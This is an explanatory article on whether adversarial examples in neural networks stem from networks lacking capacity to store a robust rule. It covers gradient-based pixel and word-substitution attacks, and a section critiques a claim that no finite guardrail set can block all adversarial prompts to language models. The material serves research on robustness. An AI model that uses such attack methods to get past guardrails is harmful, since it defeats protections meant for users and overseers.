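# Incompressibility as a possible information-theoretic reason for adversarial examples in neural networks

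## What does the incompressibility conjecture say?

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a machine-learning model err, usually by making a very small change to an input that the model handles correctly. Researchers have known since 2013 that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, but the 2019 survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* found no consensus on the cause. The incompressibility conjecture is one possible explanation. It holds that a network that gave the right answer on every input, including those an adversary might pick, would have to contain more information than it can store. Some mistakes would then be unavoidable, and an adversary would only need to find them.

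In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow and colleagues changed the pixels of a panda photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier then called the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. They calculated the changes using the classifier's gradients. In training, gradients show how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. The same calculation, applied to the pixels, shows how to adjust each pixel to increase it.

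In text, an attacker changes characters or words instead of pixels. For instance, a hypothetical program that sorts film reviews might correctly label "a tedious, badly acted mess" as negative, but label it as positive after the attacker replaces "tedious" with a rarer synonym, even though a human reader would take the same meaning from both versions.

### The terms

The perturbation budget is the largest change an adversary may make to an input, in a stated norm (a way of measuring the size of a change). The $\ell_\infty$ norm counts only the largest change to any single coordinate, so a budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255 lets the adversary change every colour value in a picture at once, each by up to 8. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so the adversary can turn one photograph into roughly 10<sup>3,780</sup> pictures. Norms suit text badly, and *Adversarially Robust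 PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) uses a more general tool, a map from each input to its set of allowed perturbations. For a film review, that set could be a list of acceptable rewordings.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly at every point within the budget. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, works with its complement, the adversarial loss:

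$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\Delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f(x+\Delta)\neq y\}\Big]$$

Here *D* is the distribution of inputs *x* with their correct answers *y*, *f* is the classifier and ε is the budget. For each input, the adversary picks the worst permitted change Δ, so the input counts as a failure if any permitted change produces a wrong answer. Researchers can't test all 10<sup>3,780</sup> pictures, so they run strong attacks and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. This count can overstate the model's robustness but can't understate it, because a better attack might succeed on some of those inputs.

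Description length is the number of bits it takes to specify an object. It is usually formalized as Kolmogorov complexity, which *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) explains as the length of the shortest program that prints the object or, for a function, computes it. A million zeros have a short description because a one-line loop prints them. An object is incompressible if it has no description much shorter than itself, as is almost certainly true of a list of a million coin flips. Changing the programming language changes an object's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed constant.

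No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. A search with limited time and memory gives an overestimate, which falls towards the true value as the limits loosen. Finding a short program therefore proves that a rule is simple, but failing to find one does little to show that the rule is complicated. This is a problem for the conjecture, which requires certain rules to be complicated.

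Capacity is how much a network can store or express, measured in parameters or bits. Once the architecture is fixed, a network with a million 16-bit parameters can store at most 16 million bits. This limit doesn't measure how well training uses that capacity. *GRAPE* (2026) cautions that capacity has more than one dimension, and cites earlier experiments in which shrinking the last stage of a network sometimes made the network more robust.

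### The five steps

With these terms, the conjecture becomes a chain:

1. Correct behaviour on all allowed inputs has a long description.
2. The network has room only for a shorter one.
3. The network is therefore wrong on some allowed input.
4. Some of the wrong inputs lie close to ordinary ones.
5. An adversary can find them.

Steps 1 to 3 concern information, step 4 concerns geometry, and step 5 concerns computation. An argument that settles one kind of step may have no bearing on the others.

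The number of allowed inputs does not establish step 1, because a short rule can cover all 10<sup>3,780</sup> of them. One such rule is "Give every picture within the budget the same label as the photograph at its centre." If the correct rule is long, something else must make it long, such as the shape of the boundary between classes. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples and AI alignment, suggests that a boundary that keeps whole balls of inputs apart is more complicated than one that only separates the points at their centres. The conjecture also requires that some short rule be right on nearly all ordinary test inputs, since networks do very well on those, while every rule that is right throughout the budget is long.

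Nakkiran built an artificial task with such a gap. Each input is a string *z* of *n* random bits with one extra number in front. The right answer is *g*(*z*), where *g* can be a table of 2<sup>*n*</sup> coin flips. The extra number also reveals the answer, but its size is no larger than the perturbation budget. A classifier that reads only the extra number makes no errors on ordinary inputs. An adversary can erase that number without exceeding the budget, and the classifier then has to work out *g*(*z*) from *z*. With *n* = 100, the table has about 10<sup>30</sup> entries and no pattern to exploit. Nakkiran proves that any classifier that runs in less than exponential time does hardly better than guessing under attack. For a table of coin flips, a counting argument gives a similar limit based on the classifier's length instead of its running time.

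In this task the whole chain holds for the obvious classifier, since the damaging change is both small and easy to find. This shows that the conjecture can be true of some task. Nakkiran concedes that a function that hard is unlikely to occur in nature, and suggests that *g* need only be too hard for networks of the size in use. Nobody has shown that even this weaker condition holds for a natural task such as recognizing a panda.

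A simpler construction in the same paper shows that a robust rule can be "more complex" without being much longer. Each coordinate of the input equals the right answer, +1 or −1, with probability 0.51, and the opposite with probability 0.49. With 100,000 coordinates, the sign of their sum is almost always the right answer, because the sum favors that answer by about 2,000, give or take about 300. An adversary who may shift every coordinate by 0.5 can move the sum by 50,000 and reverse its sign. Random noise of the same size typically moves the sum by about 90.

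Nakkiran proves that every linear rule, which checks the sign of a weighted sum, fails on a substantial share of inputs under such an attack. Rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 before adding fixes this and takes one more line of program. So the failure comes from the form of the rule and has almost nothing to do with description length.

The move from step 3 to step 4 also needs its own argument, because a network might be wrong only on pictures that look like television static, far from any photograph. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer et al., 2018) provides this argument for one synthetic dataset, in which the two classes are points on two concentric spheres. It proves a bound, for any model, that relates the error rate to the average distance from a point to the nearest error. The bound takes the error rate as given, so it applies equally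 whether the errors come from incompressibility or from poor training.

As for step 5, a wrong answer somewhere among 10<sup>3,780</sup> pictures would do harm only if someone could find it. Random sampling is a poor way to search, as the 90 against 50,000 in Nakkiran's calculation suggests, but gradients work well. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) shows this for networks with random weights, before any training. Attackers don't need access to the weights. *When DNNs go wrong* (2017), a review of several papers, describes successful attacks by people who could only submit inputs and see the predicted class.

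### Three meanings of "cannot compress"

The five steps use "incompressible" to mean that the correct rule is too long to fit in the parameters. This is close to the hypothesis Nakkiran labels (C), that a robust classifier must be more complex than a standard one, for example by having more capacity. Nakkiran separates it from two other hypotheses, that learning a robust classifier takes more data and that it takes more computation. Those two concern the difficulty of learning, whereas (C) would hold even if we already had the best possible network of a given size.

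Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar guess in a 2018 comment that *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes. He thought the smallest network that classifies all perturbations of natural images correctly is probably bigger than the smallest one that gets most of them right. He also expected that adversarial training (training on attacked inputs) would probably work with enough capacity and data. *Adversarial Examples from Dimensional Invariance* (2023) observes that a model with unlimited data and sufficient capacity could store the right answer for every possible input and so have no adversarial examples.

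*One Bit Matters* (2018) provides some early experimental support. It reports a search for the smallest simple network that could memorize a set of handwritten digits, in which attacked digits needed more parameters than clean ones. This is a weak test of the conjecture, though, because memorizing a list of attacked images differs from being right at every point around an image. The attacked images might also be harder to memorize just because the attacks add noise.

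"Compression" has a different meaning in work that attributes adversarial examples to the network discarding too much of its input. *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (2024) argues that a network often relies on a small part of the relevant information, so an attacker need only alter that part. Separate research looks at superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Activating one feature then partly activates others, and an attacker may be able to combine many of these small disturbances.

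These explanations are easy to confuse because they all use the word "compression". In the incompressibility conjecture, the correct rule can't be compressed enough to fit in the space available. Another explanation is that the network compresses its input too much and discards useful parts of it. In superposition, the network keeps the features but no longer separates them cleanly.

The explanations can also be true together. In Nakkiran's task with the coin-flip table, the standard classifier ignores all of *z*, which is an extreme form of compressing the input. A network too small to hold the table can't do better under attack. But a network with ample room for the table might also ignore *z*, because the extra number already gives perfect accuracy on ordinary inputs and training for ordinary accuracy doesn't push the network to learn more. The larger network would then be vulnerable to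 the same attack, but incompressibility would not be the cause.

### Where the idea comes from

The conjecture has no single source. Nakkiran and Christiano each state the part about network size, and the other steps draw on separate work in geometry and computation. Combining these steps into one argument is an interpretation.

A related idea comes from research on proofs about neural networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues studied very small transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) that pick the largest of several numbers, and tried to prove that a given network reaches a given accuracy. Running the network on every possible input always provides such a proof. In a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross said this takes about a minute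 and a half for four numbers but would take roughly as long as training GPT-4 for twenty. A shorter proof has to use some understanding of how the network works.

The obstacle is what Gross calls "structureless noise". In these networks, the table of numbers that determines where the network attends is almost entirely one simple pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. The remainder is small and looks nearly random, and Gross thinks the network would perform slightly better without it. A worst-case proof still has to show that these small numbers never add up to something large. Checking every combination takes a lot of computation, and assuming the worst about each number gives a bound too loose to be useful. Gross compares the task to explaining how a person grows, where a full account would also have to show that no molecule in the body acts like a poison, even one that kills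 in tiny doses.

Gross does not expect short proofs about deployed models unless developers change the models to make them easier to prove things about. If they do, Gross sees no fundamental obstacle, though it would take a great deal of work.

This resembles adversarial attacks, which also work by making many small effects line up, but it is weaker evidence for the conjecture than it may seem. In Gross's case, the proof is hard to compress, but the correct rule, "give the largest number", is very short. A network can also be right on every input even when proving it would take too much computation to be practical, so the difficulty of a proof is no sign that a bad input exists.

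### What a proof would have to specify

A theorem would need to specify the task, the networks and the perturbations. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) gives a geometric example. Its limits on robustness apply to any classifier, whatever its size, but they depend on the dimension of the data and on how the data are distributed, in particular on the classes not being too concentrated. A proof of the incompressibility conjecture would need a different kind of assumption about the task, one that guarantees that every robust rule has a long description. It would also need to limit the networks' size in bits as well as in parameters, because a single parameter of unlimited precision could store any amount of information.

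Whether robustness requires a larger network can depend on the size of the perturbation alone. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) studies networks that must fit every training point correctly throughout a small ball around it. When the balls are tiny, this takes no more parameters than fitting the points alone, up to minor factors, but the number required rises as the balls grow. The claim that robustness "needs a bigger network" is therefore too vague to prove or refute unless it specifies the perturbation size.

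Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why known methods fail: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has yet found the right algorithm. The conjecture is closest to the first, but claims only that no sufficiently small robust classifier exists. In the published version, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019) concluded that the vulnerability is probably not due to information-theoretic limits, by which they meant limits on the information in the training examples. They proved that for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples suffice to find it, given enough computing time. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* goes further, proving that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary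 learning in the worst case, up to constant factors. Neither result establishes whether the classifier would fit into a network of a given size, so neither rules out the conjecture.

Anyone stating a theorem would also have to specify whether it proves only that a bad input exists or also gives a way to find one. A proof that every network below a certain size errs on some input within the budget would not show that anyone could find that input in a reasonable time. A successful attack does find a bad input for one network, but it doesn't show whether another network of the same size, with better parameters, would have given the right answer.

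## Can a counting argument prove that a network must fail somewhere?

A counting argument can prove that a network must give some wrong answers if the right answers follow no pattern. It compares the number of functions a network of a given size can compute with the number of possible tasks.

### Counting networks against tables

If an architecture's parameters take up *S* bits, it can compute at most 2<sup>*S*</sup> functions, whatever the training method, because each setting of those bits gives one function. Suppose a coin flip decides the right answer, yes or no, for each of *N* inputs. The flips can produce 2<sup>*N*</sup> different tables of answers. With *S* = 10 and *N* = 20, there are 1,048,576 possible tables and at most 1,024 functions, so the chance that any of the functions matches a random table exactly is at most 1 in 1,024.

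A more useful version allows for some errors. Suppose a network may get a share *e* of the answers wrong, where *e* is below one half. The number of tables that agree with the network this closely is at most 2<sup>*N H*(*e*)</sup>, where *H* is the binary entropy:

$$H(e) = -e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

This is the uncertainty, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability *e*. It is 0 when *e* is 0 and rises to 1 when *e* is one half. Adding up the tables for all 2<sup>*S*</sup> functions, and ignoring any overlap, gives at most 2<sup>*S* + *N H*(*e*)</sup> tables that some network fits this well. Mathematicians call this step a union bound. Dividing by the total number of tables gives the probability for a random one:

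$$\Pr[\text{some network has error} \le e] \;\le\; 2^{\,S-N(1-H(e))}$$

If *S* falls short of *N*(1 − *H*(*e*)) by just 100 bits, this probability is below 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>.

If *S* = 1 million, *N* = 2 million and *e* = 0.11, the entropy *H*(*e*) is slightly below one half, and *N*(1 − *H*(*e*)) is about 1,000,168. The exponent is then −168, so the chance that any of the 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible networks gets 11% or less of the table wrong is less than 1 in 10<sup>50</sup>. For almost every table, therefore, even the best network makes more than 220,000 mistakes.

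A network could use a million bits to store the first million answers and guess the rest, which gives an error of 25%. Lossy compression does better by spreading the errors across all the answers. For example, a network could store only the majority answer in each group of three. That takes one bit per group and gets 25% of the answers wrong on average, whereas storing one answer and guessing the other two gets a third of them wrong. Larger groups allow better schemes. *The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) derives the same limit in a study of factual errors by language models, and shows that the best schemes approach it as the table grows. An ideal network could therefore get close to the 11% error.

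For a random table of 2 million answers, the limit works out as follows:

| Bits of parameters | Lowest possible error, for almost every table |
| --- | --- |
| 1,800,000 | about 1.3% |
| 1,000,000 | about 11% |
| 200,000 | about 32% |
| 20,000 | about 44% |

More training data or computing time can't improve on these figures. The proof requires the designer to choose the architecture before anyone flips the coins, since a designer who had seen the table could build some of the answers into it. The network must also answer from its parameters alone, without looking anything up.

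A network that can decline to answer could avoid mistakes by answering only the questions whose answers it has stored, but this isn't always the best use of limited memory. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) study a model that must distinguish random facts from a much larger number of plausible falsehoods. They prove that when memory is short, the optimal strategy gives some falsehoods high confidence, even with perfect data and training. A shortage of memory can therefore cause confident mistakes, at least for facts without a pattern.

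### How much a real network can store

To apply the bound to a real network, we need a value for *S*. The size of the parameters gives only an upper limit on *S*. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information training actually stores.

They trained small GPT-type language models on random strings of 64 tokens (the units of text these models process), choosing each token from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so each string carries 704 bits. Because the strings have no pattern, a model can predict them only by memorizing them. Better predictions allow a shorter encoding of the strings, and the number of bits saved measures how much the model has memorized.

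When there were few strings, models with enough capacity memorized all of them. As the researchers added more, the amount memorized levelled off at a value roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The average was 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit precision, so doubling the precision raised the amount memorized per parameter by less than 10%. Morris and colleagues give the capacity as about 3.6 bits per parameter.

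GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 1,556,075,200 parameters. At 3.6 bits each, it could store about 5.6 billion bits, or 700 megabytes. If that were its true limit, it would get at least about 11% of the answers wrong on a random table of 11.2 billion yes-or-no answers. Applying the 3.6-bit figure to GPT-2 XL is an extrapolation, since the models in the random-string experiments had at most about 20 million parameters.

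The measured figure also can't serve as *S* in a proof, because the counting argument needs an upper bound on capacity. The measurement is only a lower bound, since training may not find the best possible parameters, as Morris and colleagues point out. Counting all 16 bits of each parameter gives an upper bound of about 25 billion bits for GPT-2 XL, and the table would then need about 50 billion answers to guarantee the same 11% error.

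Other experiments give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compares the 3.6 bits with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, which came from synthetic facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses a method similar to that of Morris and colleagues and reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for a different family of transformers. Depending on the estimate, a model the size of GPT-2 XL can store about 1.2 to 5.6 billion bits.

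These differences hardly matter for the coin-flip table in Nakkiran's task, which has about 10<sup>30</sup> entries. Even if a network the size of GPT-2 XL used all 16 bits of every parameter, it could get at most 50.00000001% of the entries right in almost any such table.

### Real tasks are not random tables

Wang and colleagues call their random table a "null model", a baseline with no patterns that a learner could use. Some real knowledge, such as people's birthdays, is almost as patternless. A birthday takes about 8.5 bits to specify, and a person's name gives little clue to it. The birthdays of a billion people would take about 8.5 billion bits, more than GPT-2 XL could store at the measured rate.

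Wang and colleagues tested this kind of memory by teaching the language model Qwen3-8B made-up names, each paired with a random digit. They stored the new facts in a small number of added parameters. When they kept that number fixed and taught the model more facts, it made more mistakes on the facts it had been taught. With more added parameters, it could learn more facts before its mistakes increased. The experiment supports the general idea but doesn't check the formula, because the researchers could only vary the number of added parameters, which is a rough stand-in for bits of memory.

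The counting argument works because each answer in the table is independent of the others. Recognizing a panda is different because all the pictures within the perturbation budget of a photograph share one answer.

Wang and colleagues extend their theorem to this sort of structure by letting each independent fact determine the answers to several questions. A learner then needs memory only for the facts. However, they assume the learner already has the rules that connect the facts to the questions, and they don't count the bits needed to store those rules. An image classifier has to store its own rules, which must also work for photographs it has never seen.

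Language models can do a lot without storing all their training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters whose training text took up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly 1/2000 of the size of that text. In their experiments on ordinary text, models began to do better on new text once the training data exceeded their capacity. One explanation they offer is that a model without room to memorize each example has to use what the examples have in common. Limited capacity can therefore lead a network to learn a general rule, if the data has one.

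Human vision suggests that such a rule exists for many tasks. People still see a panda after an attacker changes the pixels, and a child can learn to recognize pandas from a few pictures. In image recognition, the right answer is usually whatever people would say, so a complete description of how a person recognizes pandas would also describe a robust rule. That description would be finite because brains are finite.

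This is good evidence against treating recognition as a random table, but it doesn't prove that a robust rule would fit into any particular network. Nobody knows how many bits it would take to describe such a rule, and recognizing a panda may depend on much of what a person knows about shapes, lighting and animals.

Even for a random table, the errors may all be far from ordinary inputs. Suppose people only ask about 1 million of the 2 million entries, and the designer knows which ones. A network with a million bits could store those answers and guess the others. It would get a quarter of the table wrong, but none of the entries people ask about. An attacker limited to small changes to ordinary inputs might not be able to reach any of the errors.

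One way to connect the errors to ordinary inputs is to use concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, this property places almost every point close to any set of reasonable size. Another way to make the connection is to calculate how many parameters a network needs to answer correctly throughout a ball around each training point.

### Chaitin's theorem

The counting argument for random tables would also apply to a particular real task if someone could prove that the task has no short rule. A theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin rules out the most direct way to prove this.

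The theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can check. For any consistent system that can handle basic arithmetic, there is a constant *L* such that the system can't prove, for any specific string, that its Kolmogorov complexity is above *L*. The system can still prove that such strings exist, and even that they make up almost all long strings.

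The proof uses a program that goes through every possible proof, starting with the shortest, looking for one that shows that some particular string has complexity above *L*. When it finds one, it prints the string and stops. The program consists of a fixed part, which checks proofs, and the number *L*, which takes only about log<sub>2</sub> *L* bits to write down.

Suppose the fixed part of the program takes 20,000 bits and *L* is 30,000. Writing 30,000 takes 15 bits, so the whole program has 20,015 bits. If it found a proof, it would print a string that supposedly needs a program of more than 30,000 bits. That is a contradiction, so no such proof exists.

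The constant can be small. John Baez's *Surprises in Logic* (2016) quotes Chaitin's result that, for a version of the programming language LISP, *L* is at most *N* + 2,359 bits if a program of *N* bits can encode the axioms. Baez also asked a programmer, Bruce Smith, to estimate *L* for a more ordinary programming language and standard axioms of arithmetic, and Smith guessed a few thousand bytes.

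A table of 2 million coin flips takes up 250,000 bytes. Before flipping the coins, we can prove that the table will almost certainly have no description much shorter than that. But if Smith's guess is about right, once we have the table we can't prove that it needs even 10,000 bytes. The same would be true of a complete table of the right answers for pictures of pandas.

Adding axioms helps only if they contain enough information. Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, found that proving a particular *n*-bit string to be random takes about *n* bits of axioms. To prove that a task needs 10 billion bits, we would have to put roughly that much information into the axioms, which comes close to assuming the answer.

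A guarantee based on description length must therefore take one of two forms. It can apply to a random family of tasks, as the counting bound does, and show that for almost every task in the family, every network of a given size fails somewhere. Or it can apply to a particular task and assume that the task has no short description. Experiments can't fully justify that assumption, since a table that looks random to every practical test may still come from a short program.

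Chaitin's theorem leaves open proofs that use other properties of a network. Kolmogorov complexity allows any program, however long it takes to run, whereas a network of fixed size always finishes after a known number of steps. In principle, we could run all 2<sup>*S*</sup> networks on every input in a finite table and see whether any of them gets everything right, though this would be hopeless in practice when *S* is a million bits. Nakkiran's proof that linear rules fail on one of his tasks avoids Chaitin's limit by using the form of the rule instead of its length. Similar proofs might be possible for larger networks, but they would show limits on what those networks can compute, and the same task might still have a short description.

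### Does incompleteness doom every guardrail?

Vassilev (2025) also uses Chaitin's theorem in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, which argues that any finite set of guardrails meant to stop a language model from answering forbidden prompts will let some forbidden prompt through. NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, publicized the result in June 2026. In the agency's statement, Vassilev said the proof shows there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts".

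The proof has five steps:

1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because it is always possible to make a forbidden prompt longer while keeping it forbidden.
2. For any number *n*, there are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. Some forbidden prompt *x* therefore has no program that short.
3. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this fact about some *x*. A program could then search through all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found one that the checker accepted, and print *x*.
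4. The search program needs only about log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits in addition to a fixed part. When *n* is large, the program is shorter than *n* bits, yet it prints a prompt that no program so short can print.
5. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify such a proof.

This is Chaitin's argument with the search restricted to forbidden prompts. The checker can't verify that every program that prints *x* is longer than *n* bits. But a guardrail can decide whether to block *x* without knowing how compressible *x* is, so Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow.

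Suppose an organization forbids every prompt that contains the letter z. There are infinitely many such prompts, and some are too complex for any given checker to prove that they are complex. All five steps apply, yet a one-line filter can enforce the policy perfectly by looking for a z.

The search in step 3 is also a problem, because Vassilev's program goes through every forbidden prompt up to a given length and so must be able to tell which prompts are forbidden. A program that could do that would already be a perfect guardrail for the policy, so the proof assumes that such a guardrail exists in order to show that none can.

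Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. The number of forbidden prompts is then finite, so a complete list would work as a filter, although it would be far too long to build. In one case of this proof, short programs can print every forbidden prompt, which makes the statement about complexity false. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied in this case because the checker doesn't verify the statement, but a correct checker shouldn't verify a false statement.

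A later paper, *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026), has a similar gap. Hasan considers records of an AI system's behavior, each containing an input, an output and a policy. He proves that above some level of complexity, no formal system can prove that a particular record both complies with its policy and is that complex. He then infers that no verifier can certify all complex records that comply.

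But a combined statement can be unprovable because of just one of its parts. If the policy is that a car's chosen speed must stay below 30, a verifier can read the speed from the record and certify compliance, however complex the rest of the record is. Hasan proposes attaching a proof of compliance to each output as a remedy. That would work only if such proofs exist for complex records, and the paper's own inference seems to imply that they don't.

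Vassilev may still be right that current guardrails always have weaknesses. The paper cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded. The NIST statement recommends continuing to search for weaknesses, updating the guardrails and preparing to recover from failures, which is sensible with or without the theorem.

The argument applies compression to individual prompts, whereas the incompressibility conjecture is about the rule that separates right answers from wrong ones. For a guardrail, that rule is the boundary between forbidden and allowed prompts. Vassilev comes closer to the conjecture in an informal passage arguing that a finite set of rules can't cover the endless ambiguity of language, but the theorem doesn't use that idea. A large number of prompts also doesn't by itself make the boundary complicated, as the example of the letter z shows.

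The counting bound would give a valid version of the argument. If coin flips decided which of 2 million prompts to forbid, a filter with a million bits would misjudge at least about 11% of them. Real policies, however, are often only a few pages long, though applying them takes judgement about what a prompt means. Whether a guardrail has the capacity for that judgement is unknown, and it is the same question as whether an image classifier has the capacity for a robust rule for recognizing pandas.

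## How many parameters does a robust network need?

The number depends on what the network has to do. Fitting *n* noisy training examples with a smooth function takes about *n* × *d* parameters, where *d* is the number of values in each input. Giving the right answer in a small ball around each training example can take far fewer. Doing the same around new inputs can take a number of parameters that grows exponentially with *d*, at least for some artificial tasks. These theorems are among the closest results to the incompressibility conjecture. Most of them rely on labels that follow no pattern, like those in the random tables of the counting argument.

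### Smoothness and the two-layer conjecture

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest rate at which its output can change as its input changes. Suppose a network outputs a number near +1 for pandas and near −1 for gibbons, and classifies by the sign. If the output for a photograph is +1 and the Lipschitz constant is 2, an adversary has to move the picture a distance of at least 0.5 to bring the output to 0. If the constant is 20, a distance of 0.05 might be enough.

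In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) studied two-layer networks with *k* neurons that fit *n* random points on a sphere of radius 1 in *d* dimensions, with a coin flip deciding each label. They conjectured that any such network has a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(*n*/*k*).

Just fitting the data takes about *n*/*d* neurons, or one for every *d* points. At that size, the conjectured lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is √*d*, so these networks would become steeper as the dimension grows. Keeping the constant from growing would take about *n* neurons, or one per point.

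That many neurons is also enough. In high dimensions, random points on a sphere are far apart, so each training point can have its own neuron that responds only in a small region around it, which makes the network a lookup table. The conjecture therefore implies that a much smaller two-layer network cannot fit random labels as smoothly as a lookup table does.

Bubeck and colleagues proved the conjecture in special cases, including when *n* is about equal to *d*. They also trained networks on random data and measured the steepest slope they could find. With *n* neurons, this slope stayed roughly constant as the dimension grew. With 10*n*/*d* neurons, it grew roughly in proportion to √*d*, as the conjecture predicts.

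### The universal law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a similar law for a much wider range of models, including deep networks. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The network has *p* parameters of moderate size, and a small change in the parameters changes the outputs only slightly.
2. The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions.
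3. The labels contain noise, so that even the best possible rule can't predict them perfectly.

Let σ² be the noise level, which is the average squared error of the best possible rule. With high probability over the training data, every network *f* whose average squared error on that data is below σ² by a margin γ satisfies

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

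The symbol ≳ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. For a network with 1 million parameters, *nd*/*p* is about 47, so the Lipschitz constant would have to be about 7, ignoring those factors. Lowering it to 1 would take *nd* parameters, or about 47 million.

Isoperimetry means that a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. For a function with Lipschitz constant *L*, the precise condition is

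$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\,\big]\;\le\;2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$$

where *c* depends on the distribution. It is 1 for Gaussian inputs scaled to have a typical length of 1. A function that fits labels of +1 and −1 has to be at least 1 away from its own average for at least one of the two labels. With *d* = 784 and *L* = 1, the chance that a random Gaussian input produces a value that far from the average is at most about 1 in 10<sup>170</sup>. With *L* = 7, it is still below 1 in 1,000.

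The proof starts with a single function, chosen before anyone draws the data. Suppose the labels are coin flips. On roughly half the inputs, the label is far from the function's average value, and the function matches it with probability about *e*<sup>−*d*/*L*²</sup>, ignoring constants. The probability that the function fits all *n* labels is therefore about *e*<sup>−*nd*/*L*²</sup>. With *M* functions to choose from, a union bound multiplies this by *M*, so almost certainly none of them fits unless the logarithm of *M* is at least about *nd*/*L*².

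A network with real-valued parameters can compute infinitely many functions, so Bubeck and Sellke replace these functions with a finite collection. They cover the parameter space with a grid fine enough that every network computes nearly the same function as a network at a nearby grid point. The number of grid points grows exponentially with *p*, so its logarithm is about *p*, up to a logarithmic factor. The condition becomes *p* ≥ *nd*/*L*², which rearranges to the law.

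The law of robustness adds smoothness to the counting argument. Bubeck and Sellke count parameters, but their proof can also be read as counting bits. Storing a plain random table takes one bit of the network per yes-or-no answer. In the law of robustness, each label takes about *d*/*L*² bits, where *d* is the input dimension and *L* is the network's Lipschitz constant, because a smooth function is unlikely to match the label by chance. For MNIST, that is about one bit per label when *L* is 28 and about 784 bits when *L* is 1. Under these assumptions, robustness requires storing more information.

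The extra information is the training set itself. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function made of smooth bumps, one around each training point, that fits any labels with an O(1) Lipschitz constant. Specifying it takes *n*(*d* + 1) numbers, because each point has *d* coordinates and a label. This nearly matches the lower bound, so a lookup table is again close to optimal.

The law holds however the network gets its parameters. Distillation, for example, means training a large network and then training a small one to imitate it. Bubeck and Sellke show that this can relax the bound by at most a factor logarithmic in the size of the large network.

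### Why the law needs noisy labels

Suppose a simple rule divides images into two classes, labeled 1 and −1, but 5% of the training labels are wrong at random. The best possible prediction is 0.9 for one class and −0.9 for the other, with an average squared error of 0.19. To get below 0.19 on the training set, a network has to predict, at least partly, which labels are wrong. The wrong labels have no pattern, so the network can only memorize them.

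Bubeck and Sellke's first lemma makes this exact by showing that any function that fits the data better than the noise level must be correlated with the noise. The rest of their proof shows that a small, smooth network almost certainly isn't correlated with it. Without noise the theorem would fail, because the set of possible networks might include a small, smooth one that fits the data perfectly. Bubeck and Sellke believe that similar laws may hold without noise, but expect that proving them would require studying how networks learn as well as what they can represent.

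The incompressibility conjecture supposes that the correct rule is too long for the network, whereas the law of robustness depends on random noise in the training labels, which can't be compressed. The law would not apply to a network that learned the simple rule and ignored the wrong labels, however small the network was. The law therefore supports a different explanation, in which a network becomes steep because it has memorized noise with too few parameters to do so smoothly.

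That kind of steepness is avoidable. Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, and cite experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) in which early stopping helped.

### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke also compared their law with experiments by Madry and colleagues, who had trained robust networks of different sizes on MNIST. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at around 3 million. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so the formula *nd* gives 47 million parameters if *d* is the number of pixels. But most arrangements of 784 pixels look nothing like a digit, so Bubeck and Sellke used an "effective dimension", roughly the number of independent ways in which realistic images vary. Values between 15 and 150 give 1 to 10 million parameters, which is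 closer to the experiments than the 60,000 given by the classical rule of one parameter per training example.

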